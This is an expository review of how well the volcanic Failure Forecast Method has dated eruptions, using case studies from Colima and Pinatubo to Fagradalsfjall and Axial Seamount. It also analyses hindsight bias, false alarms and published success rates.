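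The exponent p was also uncertain. Bell and colleagues obtained a p of 1.05 from a fit with the explosion time already known. Without that time, Ignatieva and colleagues obtained an average p of 1.29 from the gamma model, with a 95% range from 0.95 to 1.68.

The good fit is surprising because the earthquakes came from one small source that kept recovering and slipping again, rather than from rock breaking throughout a large volume. The source was probably in or beside the conduit, and by the end it was slipping every eight or nine seconds. The earthquakes also stayed within a narrow range of sizes, whereas fracturing rock normally produces many small earthquakes and a few large ones. Bell and colleagues conclude that different physical processes can produce the same accelerating curve.

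They suggest that magma was rising faster and faster under high gas pressure. It may have stuck and slipped against the conduit wall, or repeatedly opened a leak through a barrier that otherwise held the gas in. The explosion came slightly before the fitted failure time, perhaps when the gas pressure exceeded the strength of the plug. With either mechanism, the failure time would mark the end of the drumbeat process rather than the joining of cracks, as it does in Kilburn's theory.

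Bell and colleagues describe the Tungurahua sequence as closer to the theoretical ideal than any reported before. It therefore shows how well the method can work under excellent conditions, and the volcano's next explosion may well be harder to date.

### Slow trends at Shinmoedake

At Shinmoedake, in southern Japan, even two seismic stations about 1 km from the crater recorded no significant acceleration in the earthquake rate before the eruptions of 2011 and 2017–18. Ichihara, Ohminato and colleagues (2023), in *Seismic background level (SBL) growth can reveal slowly developing long-term eruption precursors*, found a much weaker signal in eleven years of data.

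The study tracked background shaking instead of earthquakes. It measured shaking between 3.5 and 7 hertz each night in overlapping ten-second windows and took the 20th percentile of each night's values, which removed most earthquakes and much of the noise people make. It then smoothed the result over a week to reduce the effects of weather. Before each eruption, this background level rose slowly for months, while ordinary daily averages did not clearly show the early rise.

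The inverse of the background level fell along a fairly straight line, so Ichihara and colleagues fitted it with α = 2. The table compares the results with the eruptions.

| Eruption | Data in the fit | Failure time | Actual onset | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25 August 2010 to 13 January 2011 | 27 March 2011 | late January 2011 | about 2 months late |
| 2017 | 1 August 2016 to 9 October 2017 | 17 February 2018 | 11 October 2017 | about 4 months late |
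| 2018 | 17 November 2017 to 28 February 2018 | 30 August 2018 | 1 March 2018 | about 6 months late |

These hindsight fits showed a real warning sign but did not date the eruptions. The data for the 2018 fit ended the day before the eruption, yet the fitted line still put the eruption six months away.

Ichihara and colleagues treat the time of infinite rate as an upper limit, so an earlier eruption does not contradict their fit. Stopping the line at a single finite failure rate would not have given good dates for both eruptions, because the background level on the fitted lines at the end of the data was about six times as high in 2018 as in 2011.

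The background level also rose in 2013 and 2014, but no eruption followed. That rise came in steps and had a different mix of frequencies, so with experience forecasters might learn to distinguish it from a rise that precedes an eruption. Heavy summer rain also raised the level, especially at a station near a river. The signal seems more useful as a reason to watch a quiet volcano closely than as a way to forecast an eruption date.

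### The Colima forecast of November 1998

The November 1998 eruption of Volcán de Colima was forecast before it began. De la Cruz-Reyna and Reyes-Dávila (2001), in *A model to describe precursory material-failure phenomena*, state that they tested their model on the eruption of July 1994 "in hindsight" and on that of November 1998 "in foresight". Zobin, Luhr and colleagues (2002), in *Overview of the 1997–2000 activity of Volcán de Colima, México*, confirm that the 1998 forecast was made in advance. The two scientists made it late on 12 November, and the volcano's scientific advisory committee received it as a memorandum on 13 November. It gave a high probability of an eruption between 16 and 18 November.

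Their model treats the volcano as a material that behaves partly like a spring and partly like a thick fluid. (Its name, Kelvin–Voigt, has nothing to do with Barry Voight.) Under constant stress, the strain rate is

strain rate = B / (1 + st)

where B and s are constants. If s is positive the movement slows down, and if s is zero it stays steady. If s is negative the movement accelerates and its rate becomes infinite at t = −1/s. Turning the equation upside down gives

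1 / strain rate = (1 + st) / B

which is the straight inverse-rate line for α = 2. The model can also handle a changing load.

De la Cruz-Reyna and Reyes-Dávila based their forecast on seismic energy, calculated from the squared amplitude of shaking at the station nearest the crater. They used data from the first twelve days (288 hours) of November. Three sets of model parameters gave three failure times, which defined the forecast window.

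The energy release departed from the curve around midday on 16 November, just as the window opened, slowing for about a day before picking up again. On the morning of 18 November the authorities evacuated about 180 people from Yerbabuena, 8 km from the crater, and about 120 people left Juan Barragán, 10 km away, that day. Lava began to emerge during the night of 19 to 20 November, and a helicopter crew saw the new dome at 07:30. By the next morning, avalanches of hot rock and ash from the dome were travelling up to 4.5 km from the crater.

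The forecast came seven days before the eruption, which began one to two days after the forecast window ended. Zobin and colleagues call it a major success, and I see no reason to disagree.

The small error still mattered. CNN's *Lava flows, not blows, at Mexican volcano* (1998) reported that authorities were planning to let residents of one evacuated village return home, but had to delay their return when the lava appeared.

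The committee had other reasons besides the seismic curve to expect an eruption. The ground had been swelling for a year, and sulphur dioxide output, mostly below 100 tonnes a day until September, had reached 400 tonnes a day on 30 October. In January 1998, two other members had used changes in the volcano's gases to forecast a lava eruption, "maybe this year". The model added a date to this expectation, which was valuable because four earlier earthquake swarms since November 1997 had ended without any lava.

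Despite their success, De la Cruz-Reyna and Reyes-Dávila stress that an eruption may not come at the estimated time, or at all, and that some eruptions come without an acceleration. Reyes-Dávila and De la Cruz-Reyna (2002), in *Experience in the short-term eruption forecasting at Volcán de Colima, México*, likewise report that continuous seismic data allowed them to recognise precursors days ahead only "in some cases".

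### What the close forecasts have in common

The successful cases involved different mechanisms. Curves from a swelling dome, many small faults and one repeating source all gave roughly the right eruption time. A close date is therefore poor evidence that the rock was failing in the way the theory describes.

The eruptions that the method dated well share good records. Geologists measured the crater floor at Mount St. Helens, and the forecasts for Tungurahua and Colima each relied on a station close to the vent. One process also seems to have dominated each record long enough to show a clear trend. At Shinmoedake the instruments were just as close, but the trend was so slow that the eruptions began long before the inverse-rate line reached zero.

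The errors look small partly because little time was left before the eruptions. On the evening of 12 November, the middle of the Colima window was four and a half days away and the eruption was seven days away, so the forecast missed by a little over a third of the true waiting time. At Tungurahua, the estimate made 15 hours ahead missed by about 40% of the waiting time. The same percentage error would be a few hours on the last day, but more than a week when a month remains.

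In several cases, scientists also had other reasons to expect an eruption. Mount St. Helens had erupted repeatedly after similar warning signs, Redoubt had exploded less than three weeks before 2 January, and a year of gas and ground measurements supported the Colima forecast. Cornelius concluded that the calculation should never be used alone. A forecaster at a volcano without such evidence would have much less reason to believe the calculated date.

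## Eruptions and unrest for which the method misled

The Failure Forecast Method works only when unrest speeds up and then ends in an eruption. Some volcanoes erupt after the unrest has slowed down, or after hardly any unrest. At others, the unrest speeds up but the magma stays underground. Most of the evidence for both these failures and the method's successes comes from analysis after the event.

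### Fagradalsfjall grew quieter before it erupted

The Reykjanes Peninsula in south-west Iceland had not erupted for about 800 years when magma began to force open a crack, called a dyke, under the mountain Fagradalsfjall in February 2021. The dyke grew to about 9 km long. The monitoring network detected more than 53,000 earthquakes, the largest of magnitude 5.6 on 24 February, before lava came out on the evening of 19 March. Sigmundsson, Parks and colleagues (2022) report in *Deformation and seismicity decline before the 2021 Fagradalsfjall eruption* that the earthquakes and ground movement had been declining for several days by then.

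One satellite positioning station north-west of the dyke moved about 4 mm a day at first and sped up to about 14 mm a day on 3 March. A straight line through the inverse rates for 24 February and 3 March reaches zero on about 6 March, so the method would have forecast the eruption 13 days too early. After 3 March the station slowed until it was almost still when the eruption began, and a falling rate gives no failure time.

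Changes in the seismic network cannot explain the decline in earthquakes. The automatic system missed small earthquakes when the swarms were most intense, and the observatory connected extra stations in early March. Both effects would have made the later counts too high relative to the earlier ones.

Sigmundsson and colleagues attribute the decline to the release of stress that plate movements had stored in the crust over centuries. This stress had helped hold the dyke open. The dyke's growth and slip on the faults around it released the stress, starting at the bottom of the brittle crust. Magma then had to climb higher before it could push sideways into the dyke. Supporting this taller column of magma took up more of the pressure at the source, leaving less to drive the flow.

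In their model, each extra kilometre of height reduces the flow by about 4.3 cubic metres per second. A flow of 32 cubic metres per second at the base of the dyke, 6 km down, would therefore shrink to about 6 at the surface. This is close to their estimate of 7 for the start of the eruption, which also agrees with observations. The top kilometre of crust in a volcanic rift is already fractured and weak, so the magma could break through it with few earthquakes and little ground movement.

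The method assumes that stress in the rock stays nearly constant while damage builds up, but at Fagradalsfjall the intrusion released the stress before the eruption started.

Other volcanoes have quietened before erupting. Earthquakes and ground movement both declined before the flank eruption of Eyjafjallajökull, also in Iceland, in March 2010, and nobody issued an immediate warning. At Redoubt, before its activity in 1989–90 and 2009, and at Telica in Nicaragua in 1999, only the earthquakes are known to have declined, according to Sigmundsson and colleagues. Some researchers attribute such declines to sealed gas pathways, which let pressure build quietly. At Tolbachik in 1975–76, earthquake swarms decreased sharply one or two days before new fissures opened.

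At Fagradalsfjall, the locations of the earthquakes could have been more useful to a forecaster than their number. Two days before the eruption, most earthquakes were small and concentrated in two swarms, one at the future eruption site. In the last 15 hours, about 20 earthquakes struck there less than 1 km below the surface, and their signals lacked high frequencies, as is typical of shallow sources. The decline in earthquake numbers was ambiguous because several earlier intrusions on the peninsula since December 2019 had ended without an eruption.

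### Piton de la Fournaise accelerates only on average

Piton de la Fournaise, on Réunion, erupted 15 times between 1988 and 2001. Collombet, Grasso and Ferrazzini (2003), in *Seismicity rate before eruptions on Piton de la Fournaise volcano*, found that daily earthquake counts gave little indication of any single eruption until a few hours beforehand. They then aligned the 15 records by eruption date and averaged them, as Chastin and Main did for Kilauea. The average count rose over the last two weeks before eruption as a power law with p = 0.7 ± 0.2, which corresponds to an α of about 2.4.

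This average is more trustworthy than the one from Kilauea. The seismic network stayed the same throughout, and the eruptions were at least 30 days apart, so no earthquake fell in the two-week run-up to more than one eruption.

A forecaster still could not have used this acceleration to date an eruption. Collombet and colleagues found the same kind of acceleration when they also averaged the records before 348 days that had 5 to 20 earthquakes each and were not close to any eruption. Earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, so a busy day often comes at the end of a growing cascade, even without any change in the magma. Collombet and colleagues suggest that this triggering caused roughly as many earthquakes as the magma did directly. If so, random bursts of triggered earthquakes would hide the trend in any single record.

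The last hours before each eruption looked different, but they gave no usable curve either. Grasso and Zaliapin's *Predictability of Volcano Eruption* describes a jump from fewer than 20 earthquakes a day to a rate equivalent to more than 2,000 a day. The rate then stayed roughly constant, at between 60 and 300 earthquakes an hour depending on the eruption, until lava appeared. This final crisis lasted four hours on average. The inverse rate during such a crisis is flat, so it never reaches zero.

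Grasso and Zaliapin suggest that the jump marks the moment when magma leaves its reservoir. If so, the reservoir fails before the earthquakes become frequent enough to fit. There is also little rock breaking to measure. An average crisis produced about 500 earthquakes, whereas *Forecasting Volcanic Eruptions* gives up to about 10,000 for the unrest before an eruption at a closed, steep-sided volcano.

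Because there was no trend to extrapolate, Grasso and Zaliapin tested a simpler rule for warning more than a day ahead. An alarm starts when the number of earthquakes in the past five days exceeds a threshold, and it lasts for five days or until an eruption. At one threshold, alarms were active 20% of the time and caught 65% of the eruptions, or about ten of the 15. Random alarms active for the same share of the time would catch about three, so the earthquake count has some predictive value.

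However, more than 90% of the alarms were false. The five-day alarms covered a fifth of the 13 years, so there were nearly 200 of them, but there were only 15 eruptions to predict. Grasso and Zaliapin also chose the five-day periods because they worked best on these same eruptions.

The paper compares its result with earlier work at Etna, which found clusters of regional earthquakes within the 40 days before nine of 11 flank eruptions, but no significant pattern for the ten summit eruptions of the same period. This difference fits Kilburn's theory, which covers flank eruptions but not those from an open summit vent.

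The useful warning sign at Piton de la Fournaise was the jump itself in the daily earthquake count. The count was usually three or four, but it exceeded 60 on the day of every eruption. It passed 60 in only two other crises, in July 1991 and November 1996, when the magma stayed underground. A threshold of 60 a day would thus have caught all 15 eruptions, with two false alarms.

Grasso and Zaliapin say that this threshold gives a few hours' warning, but that cannot be true for every eruption. The May 1988 crisis lasted half an hour. Even at 300 earthquakes an hour, the count would have taken 12 minutes to reach 60, leaving at most 18 minutes' warning.

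### Pinatubo's first lava came a week before the forecast date

On 11 June 1991, Cornelius and Voight obtained the correct date for Pinatubo's first large explosion. They later tested what the method would have given a few days earlier, using data from 31 May to 09:00 on 7 June. For each of two stations, they averaged RSAM over three-hour intervals and fitted a straight line to the inverse values. The lines reached zero at 00:30 on 14 June for station UBOZ and at 07:45 on 16 June for station PIEZ.

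Steam and ash rose 8 km above the volcano on the afternoon of 7 June, eight hours after the data ended. Observers saw a new lava dome the next morning. The table compares the two failure times with the main events.

| Event | Time | Error at UBOZ | Error at PIEZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and ash explosion, then lava dome | 7 June, 17:00 | 6.3 days late | 8.6 days late |
| First large explosive eruption | 12 June, 08:51 | 1.7 days late | 4.0 days late |
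| Climactic eruption | 15 June, 13:42 | 37 hours early | 18 hours late |

How accurate the two dates look depends on which event counts as the eruption, and an analyst who knows the outcome can choose the event that fits best. A forecaster who took the lines literally on 7 June would have expected to wait about a week, when lava was less than a day from reaching the surface.

Cornelius and Voight combined results from the two stations into an eruption window from 08:45 on 12 June to the evening of 20 June. The first large eruption came six minutes after the window opened. Although the window was more than eight days long, it excluded the first lava.

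Part of the error came from averaging over three hours, which smoothed out the rapid rise in shaking on 7 June. When Cornelius and Voight used ten-minute values for that day, the inverse trend reached zero at 16:48, close to the time of the explosion. But the rise came so late and so fast that a forecaster would have had only hours to react. It was also just one step in the eruption, while the three-hour averages tracked the longer build-up.

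The unrest at Pinatubo contained many such steps, which Cornelius and Voight call "jogs", short periods in which the rate speeds up or slows down against the main trend. A slow-down can shift the whole trend later. The lull that ruined their fit in the early hours of 14 June could have been a pause in a longer acceleration or a sign that an eruption was close, since they warn that earthquakes commonly decrease just before an eruption. Explosions resumed less than 11 hours after that fit.

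Smith and Kilburn (2010), in *Forecasting eruptions after long repose intervals from accelerating rates of rock fracture*, used a different record, counts of volcano-tectonic earthquakes, and treated 7 June as the start of the eruption. They grouped the earthquakes into bins of equal number instead of equal duration, which made the forecast more precise. This time the forecast date was early, by 24 hours.

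Smith and Kilburn interpret the computed time as the moment when a new conduit formed. They attribute the continued high rate of earthquakes over the next day to the conduit widening and to friction as the magma rose. A forecaster could use this explanation only if they knew the delay in advance, as with the early dates for the dome collapses at Soufrière Hills.

Scientists at Pinatubo had better short-term signs than the fitted lines. Besides the drop in sulphur dioxide by 5 June, the volcano's flank tilted outwards faster on 6 June, and earthquakes under the summit kept increasing until the following afternoon. The Philippine volcano institute warned on 5 June that an eruption was possible within two weeks, and on 7 June it shortened this to 24 hours. Before two of the large explosions on 12 and 13 June, two to four hours of long-period earthquakes allowed scientists to give specific warnings.

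Cornelius and Voight accept that their method could not have improved much on how officials handled the crisis. About 25,000 people had orders to leave by 9 June, and the total later exceeded 58,000.

### Steam explosions can come with almost no build-up

Some volcanoes explode without much new magma reaching the surface. Gas and heat from magma below enter the groundwater, while minerals clog the cracks above and form a seal. Pressure grows under the seal until it breaks. Stix, de Moor and Aiuppa (2025), in *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions*, review six sudden eruptions from roughly the past decade. Four of them involved heated groundwater, and nobody had forecast five of the six.

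The deadliest of these eruptions, at Ontake in Japan, killed at least 58 people near the summit on 27 September 2014. About 3,000 volcano-tectonic earthquakes and 28 long-period earthquakes preceded it, beginning abruptly around 6 September. Routine satellite positioning showed no clear ground movement. Researchers later combined the signals from several stations to reduce noise and found slight swelling that had started a month or more before the eruption. A slow seismic pulse, probably from a crack opening towards the surface, came 25 seconds before the explosion.

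The seals can contain weak minerals such as clay, so they may break without the long sequence of small fractures that produces a smooth acceleration. Shallow systems also have less rock between the trapped gas and the surface.

Poás, in Costa Rica, gave more warning, but its earthquake counts would have given a poor forecast of the eruption date. Long-period earthquakes exceeded 300 a day at times in February 2017 and fell below 100 a day in March. They then jumped to more than 600 a day after a swarm of volcano-tectonic earthquakes on 26 March. A straight line through two inverse rates a week apart, one before the jump and one after, would have reached zero within a day or two of the second. The main eruptions began on 13 April, 18 days after the swarm.

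Gas was a much better sign at Poás. The ratio of sulphur dioxide to carbon dioxide rose from below 0.07 in mid to late March to 0.44 on 1 April and above 5 after 9 April. Stix and colleagues interpret this as magmatic gas breaking through the seal. Officials closed the national park on 9 April because of the strong gas emissions, and five days later volcanic bombs hit the visitors' viewing platform. Still, no one had formally forecast the time or size of that eruption.

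At Whakaari in December 2019, the method's result depended on which feature of the tremor an analyst measured. In hindsight, the shrinking gaps between bands of tremor gave a date close to the eruption, but the strength of the tremor gave no date. The strength decreased on 2 December and again on 6 December, so inverse RSAM would have been rising in the final week. Two strong bursts of tremor, 17.5 and 16.2 hours before the eruption, probably marked the first failure of the seal. They came early enough to keep visitors off the island if someone had recognised what they meant.

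Stix and colleagues regard banded tremor as one of the most useful warnings for such eruptions, but it cannot always be used to calculate a date. At Soufrière St. Vincent in the Caribbean, bands appeared about 30 hours before the first explosion of April 2021. They stayed about 2.5 hours apart, so there was no shrinking gap to extrapolate to zero. Scientists still recognised the tremor in real time, saw that the lava dome was growing faster, and could warn people without a calculated date.

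Forecasters had less evidence to use at Ontake. Stix and colleagues advise treating any sudden increase in activity at such a quiet volcano, even a small one, as potentially important. A forecaster in September 2014 could have seen that the earthquakes had started. But most swarms end without an eruption, so closing the summit each time one started would lead to many false alarms.

### Cotopaxi's magma broke the rock and stopped

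Cotopaxi, in Ecuador, had been quiet for at least 73 years when its earthquakes increased in April 2015. According to a conference abstract by Steele, Kilburn and colleagues (2016), the earthquake rate was high but roughly steady for about 80 days and then grew exponentially for another 80. For the last 15 days or so, it grew faster than exponentially, following the curve that gives a straight inverse-rate line.

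That line reached zero on 25 September, the computed failure date. The earthquake rate dropped rapidly three or four days earlier, on 21–22 September, but no major eruption followed. Steele and colleagues infer that the magma body ruptured and that magma moved into the rock near the surface.

A forecaster would have had good reasons to trust the forecast date. The sequence followed the order that Kilburn's theory predicts for a volcano becoming active after a long quiet period. The exponential and straight-line stages also gave the same ratio of stress to rock strength. Under Kilburn's rule of waiting until the inverse rate has halved, the date would have become usable around 16 September, five or six days before the earthquake rate dropped.

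The calculation was nearly right about when the rock would break, but as an eruption forecast it would have been a false alarm. Random scatter caused the false alarms in the simulations in *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes*. Better statistics can reduce those false alarms but would not have helped at Cotopaxi. Steele and colleagues conclude that the earthquake trends alone could not show whether the magma would erupt or stall.

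The 1982–84 uplift at Campi Flegrei also ended without an eruption, although its earthquakes led to the partial evacuation of Pozzuoli in October 1983, according to *The Failure Forecast Method applied to the GPS and seismic data*. The failure that the method forecasts may also be smaller than the rupture of a magma body. Tárraga, Carniel and colleagues (2006) tested whether the method could predict when individual earthquakes would occur at the Teide–Pico Viejo volcanoes on Tenerife, in *On the predictability of volcano-tectonic events by low frequency seismic noise analysis*. The time at which an inverse-rate line reaches zero during unrest could therefore mark the next earthquake rather than an eruption.

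The clearest sign available at Cotopaxi was the sudden drop in earthquakes before 25 September. From this drop, a forecaster could infer that the rock had probably broken already and that the computed date no longer meant much, but not what the magma would do next. A drop does not reliably indicate a stalled intrusion. Earthquakes also decreased at Fagradalsfjall and Redoubt, and both volcanoes erupted, although at Pinatubo the earthquake rate stayed high for a day after the computed rupture while magma climbed to the surface.

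## Success rates in hindsight and in real time

Measuring how often the method works requires counting its failures as carefully as its successes across many eruptions. In 2011, 23 years after Voight's article in *Nature*, Bell and colleagues wrote that researchers routinely used the method in retrospect but had never formally evaluated its performance.

### Published errors for eleven eruptions

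In *Forecasting Multiphase Magma Failure at the Laboratory Scale Using Acoustic Emission Data*, Vasseur, Wadsworth and Dingwell collected the published forecast errors for eleven eruptions at seven volcanoes. They define the error as

|t_e − t_f| / t_e

where t_e is the actual eruption time and t_f the forecast time. The smallest value is 0.002, for Redoubt in 1989–90, and the largest is 0.36, for Pinatubo in 1991. The table gives seven of the eleven eruptions. The last column is a rough conversion into ordinary time, obtained by multiplying the ratio by the length of the record.

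| Eruption | Length of record | Published error | Rough error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redoubt, 1989–90 | 6–11 days | 0.002–0.006 | 20 minutes to 1.5 hours |
| Villarrica, 2000 | 7 days | 0.01 | 2 hours |
| Soufrière Hills, 1995 | 15 days | 0.03 | 11 hours |
| Colima, 2005 | 10 hours to 2 days | 0.07–0.14 | 40 minutes to 7 hours |
| Colima, 1998 | 16–19 days | 0.07–0.17 | 1 to 3 days |
| Etna, 1989 | 14 months | 0.13–0.18 | 8 to 11 weeks |
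| Pinatubo, 1991 | 6–8 days | 0.04–0.36 | 6 hours to 3 days |

These ratios are hard to compare because both times are measured from the start of the record. An error of about 0.13 means a few hours at Colima in 2005 but two months at Etna. The Etna forecast was much less useful, but its ratio looks as good because its record was about a thousand times longer than the shortest one from Colima.

The analyst can also shrink the ratio without improving the forecast by starting the record earlier. For the Colima eruption of November 1998, the middle of the forecast window was about two and a half days early. The record began on 1 November, 19 days before the eruption, so the ratio is 0.13. If a record beginning on 1 October had given the same date, the ratio would be 0.05. Published records for the 1985 Mount St. Helens eruption range from 4 days to about 200 days, so the choice of start could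 change the ratio by a factor of 50.

Dividing the error by the time left until the eruption when the forecaster made the calculation would be more informative. At Colima, seven days were left, so the result is 0.36 instead of 0.13. This measure can't be calculated for a hindsight fit that uses data up to the onset, because no time was left. That is appropriate, since such a fit reveals little about forecasting.

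Vasseur, Wadsworth and Dingwell see little evidence in these figures that one type of volcano, eruption or magma is easier to forecast than another. They think the placement and quality of the instruments, the fitting technique and perhaps the type of earthquake matter more. This is plausible, but a real difference between volcanoes could easily go unnoticed in a sample of eleven eruptions with such different records.

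### Why published successes are a biased sample

The same paper warns that researchers may be less likely to report unsuccessful forecasts. This can greatly inflate the method's apparent success rate. Suppose the method correctly dates 36 out of 100 eruptions, and researchers publish every success but only one failure in five. The literature would then contain 36 successes and about 13 failures, for an apparent success rate of about 73%.

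Selection also happens within a single study, when an analyst tries several stations, earthquake types and starting days and publishes the most accurate forecast. If each attempt had a 36% chance of coming close and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would come close 89% of the time. Real attempts share much of their data, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 36%.

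Nobody knows how many failed fits remain unpublished, so the published errors can't be corrected for them. The collection includes only a few forecasts made before the eruption. One of these, for Colima in 1998, has a larger error than most of the hindsight fits. One case can't prove a bias, but a larger error is what one would expect if hindsight fits make the method look more accurate than it is.

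Vasseur, Wadsworth and Dingwell name two exceptions, studies that aimed mainly to improve inaccurate forecasts. Salvage and Neuberg studied the dome collapses at Soufrière Hills. *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method* (2015) describes an automatic system that Boué, Lesage and colleagues built for Colima and then tried on a much larger set of eruptions.

### An automatic forecast with a probability for each date

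Boué and colleagues first use a computer program to find seismic events in the continuous record and sort them by type. They can therefore process years of data by the same rules, without an analyst choosing events after seeing when the volcano erupted.

Because the program makes mistakes, Boué and colleagues describe each earthquake rate by a probability distribution, based on how well the program performed in tests, rather than by a single number. Suppose it labels 50 events in one day as long-period earthquakes, and nine out of ten such labels were correct in earlier tests. Then about 45 of those labels are probably correct, give or take 2, and the program will also have missed some long-period earthquakes.

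They then use Bayes' rule to estimate the eruption time and the exponent together:

P(t_f, α | data) ∝ P(data | t_f, α) × P(t_f, α)

The last term is the probability given to each combination of failure time and exponent before the data came in. The middle term is the probability of the observed rates if that combination were true. Multiplying the two and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the updated probability of each combination. For each possible eruption date, adding up the updated probabilities across all exponents gives the probability of that date.

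The made-up record that rises from 10 earthquakes a day on day 0 to 50 on day 8, with failure on day 10, shows how uncertainty about α affects the forecast. Suppose the forecaster at first considers every whole day from day 9 to day 30 equally likely, and the counts have Poisson scatter. If the forecaster knows that α is 2, the probability of failure is 64% for day 10, 26% for day 11 and 10% for all the other days together. If α is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2, the same data give a probability of 22% for day 10 and nearly two-thirds for day 13 or later. A forecast that fixes α at 2 when it could be 1.5 therefore understates the uncertainty in the failure time.

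Boué and colleagues repeat the calculation as each new piece of data arrives, and judge the forecast by two criteria:

- **Spread:** the probability distribution for the eruption time should be narrow.
- **Stability:** the forecast time should stay about the same as the record grows.

A forecast can pass one test and fail the other. A short burst of earthquakes may produce a narrow distribution centred on the next day, but the distribution then moves later each day that the volcano does not erupt. A forecast can also stay centred on the same date while its range remains weeks wide. An observatory could apply both tests during a crisis because neither requires knowing the outcome.

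The 2015 test used long-period earthquakes before explosions at Colima. When the earthquake rate accelerated in a single phase, the forecasts became accurate and reliable once about 80% of the sequence had passed. The records from 2005 lasted 10 to 50 hours, so this would leave roughly 2 to 10 hours of warning. Sequences with several accelerations were harder to forecast, which is a serious limitation because unrest often speeds up in bursts.

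### Sixty-four eruptions replayed

Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2016), in *Performance of the 'material Failure Forecast Method' in real-time situations*, applied the system to 13 years of recordings from Colima, 10 years from Piton de la Fournaise and several months from Merapi, on the Indonesian island of Java. The recordings contained 64 sequences of unrest that led to eruptions. The sequences varied in complexity, and some consisted mainly of volcano-tectonic earthquakes and others mainly of long-period earthquakes.

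Of the 64 sequences, 62% were suitable for the method. The system successfully forecast half of all eruptions with the complete record and 36% in "real time". Among the cases that met both reliability criteria, 83% of the real-time forecasts were successful.

About 40 sequences suited the method, which dated about 32 eruptions in hindsight and 23 in real time. If all 23 real-time forecasts met the criteria, then about 28 forecasts met them in total, and about five of those were wrong. For the remaining 36 or so eruptions, the system produced no forecast that met the criteria.

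The 36% is the relevant figure for someone living near one of these volcanoes who wants to know whether the method will give a reliable warning before the next eruption, while the 83% matters to a forecaster who already has a date that meets the criteria. More than half of the eruptions came without such a date, so an observatory could not treat the lack of one as reassurance.

The success rate drops from half to 36% in real time because forecasters do not yet have the end of the record. About nine eruptions could be dated only with data that would have arrived too late. Better fitting might recover some of these, but it could do little for the roughly 24 eruptions whose precursors did not suit the method.

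"Real time" here means a replay of existing recordings, not live forecasts. The automatic procedure removes many choices that an analyst could make with the eruption date in mind, but the researchers knew which periods ended in eruptions. They had also developed the method on explosions at Colima, which supplied more than half of the total recording time, so the test was not entirely independent of the method's development.

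The 2016 abstract does not specify how close to the eruption, in hours or days, a forecast had to fall to count as successful. Without that margin, readers cannot fairly compare the 36% success rate with another method's. The margin matters most at volcanoes that erupt often, where even a random date will sometimes fall close to an eruption.

### False alarms are missing from the 83%

The 83% figure comes from sequences that all ended in eruptions, so it measures how often the method's date was right when an eruption followed. It is easy to misread as the chance that a volcano will erupt when the method gives a reliable date.

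Estimating the chance of an eruption also requires counting the times when unrest met both criteria and then faded away. If this had happened 28 times in the same 23 years of recordings, there would have been 56 apparently reliable forecasts, of which 23, or 41%, were correct. With only five such episodes, the figure would be 70%, and the published rates are compatible with either percentage.

Continuous recordings suit this count because an automatic system can run through quiet years as well as the weeks before eruptions. *Using volcanic tremor for eruption forecasting at White Island volcano, New Zealand* reports such a count, and most days inside a forecast window passed without an eruption. Most of the alarms in Grasso and Zaliapin's simpler test at Piton de la Fournaise were also false. Neither result carries over to Boué and colleagues' system, whose criteria may reject many false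 alarms, but both show that a success rate can leave out a large number of them.

### The same approach at other volcanoes

The doctoral thesis *Forecasting volcanic eruptions based on massive seismic data processing* provides a partly independent check. It applied the Bayesian approach to 27 eruptions of Piton de la Fournaise between 2014 and 2021, and to two volcanoes in Peru, Ubinas and Sabancaya. Neural networks detected and classified the earthquakes, and found 1.5 times as many volcano-tectonic events as the observatories' catalogues.

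The table compares the results for Piton de la Fournaise with those from 2016. The 2016 numbers are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | 64 eruptions at three volcanoes | 27 eruptions of Piton de la Fournaise |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to the method | about 40 (62%) | 23 (85%) |
| Met both reliability criteria | about 28 (44%) | 8 (30%) |
| Successfully forecast in the replay | about 23 (36%) | 7 (26%) |
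| Success rate when the criteria were met | 83% | 87.5% |

The success rate for forecasts that met the criteria held up well on new data, which is encouraging because most methods do worse. However, it is based on only eight forecasts, seven of them successful, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 98%. For the 28 or so cases from 2016, the range is about 64% to 92%.

More earthquakes and a larger share of suitable sequences did not lead to more successful forecasts at this volcano. For 15 of the 23 sequences that suited the method in hindsight, it never produced a date precise and stable enough to trust.

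Here too the margin for success matters, because a 26% success rate would be impressive with a margin of a day but much less so with a margin of a week. With 27 eruptions in eight years, a date picked at random would fall within a day of an eruption about 2% of the time and within a week of one about 13% of the time.

The method did far worse in Peru. At Ubinas it forecast 15 of 330 explosions, or 4.55%, using long-period earthquakes. At Sabancaya it could not be used, because earthquakes did not increase significantly before the explosions. Combining all the explosions at Ubinas with the eruptions of Piton de la Fournaise would give a success rate of about 6%, which would not represent either volcano. The 36% from 2016 has the same problem, because it is an average over three volcanoes, and a different selection could have produced a much higher or lower figure.

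All of these volcanoes also erupt often enough to provide plenty of earthquakes for training a classifier. The detection model in the thesis was trained on about 16,300 events. A volcano that becomes active after several centuries of quiet has no such archive, so an observatory there would have to use a model trained elsewhere or have analysts classify the earthquakes by hand.

The thesis also examined a second precursor at Piton de la Fournaise, small changes in the speed of seismic waves through the volcano. At least a day before 12 of the 27 eruptions, the apparent speed changed by 0.15% or more. Ten eruptions had both this signal and an accelerating earthquake rate, 13 had one of the two, and four had neither. Using both signals would give some sign of unrest before more eruptions than using either alone. However, a change in wave speed does not give an eruption date, and these counts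 do not account for false alarms.

### Open forecasts at Axial Seamount

Only live forecasts can rule out hindsight, which can always affect retrospective tests. Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano nearly 500 km off Oregon, is a good place to make live forecasts. It erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015, poses no danger to people, and has a network of seafloor pressure sensors and seismometers connected to shore by cable.

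William Chadwick, a geophysicist at Oregon State University, and Scott Nooner of the University of North Carolina Wilmington have publicly forecast eruptions at Axial Seamount for years. About seven months before the 2015 eruption, they correctly predicted that the volcano would erupt within a one-year window. They based this on how far the seafloor had swelled before earlier eruptions, not on Voight's relation. Later attempts with the same approach failed because the rate of swelling kept changing.

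Axial's swelling and earthquakes both picked up in early 2024, which led to a forecast that the volcano would erupt before the end of 2025. It did not, even though the seafloor had risen higher than before the 2015 eruption. In *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn't erupt in 2025 after all*, Chadwick told Science News, "In retrospect, we got lucky in 2015."

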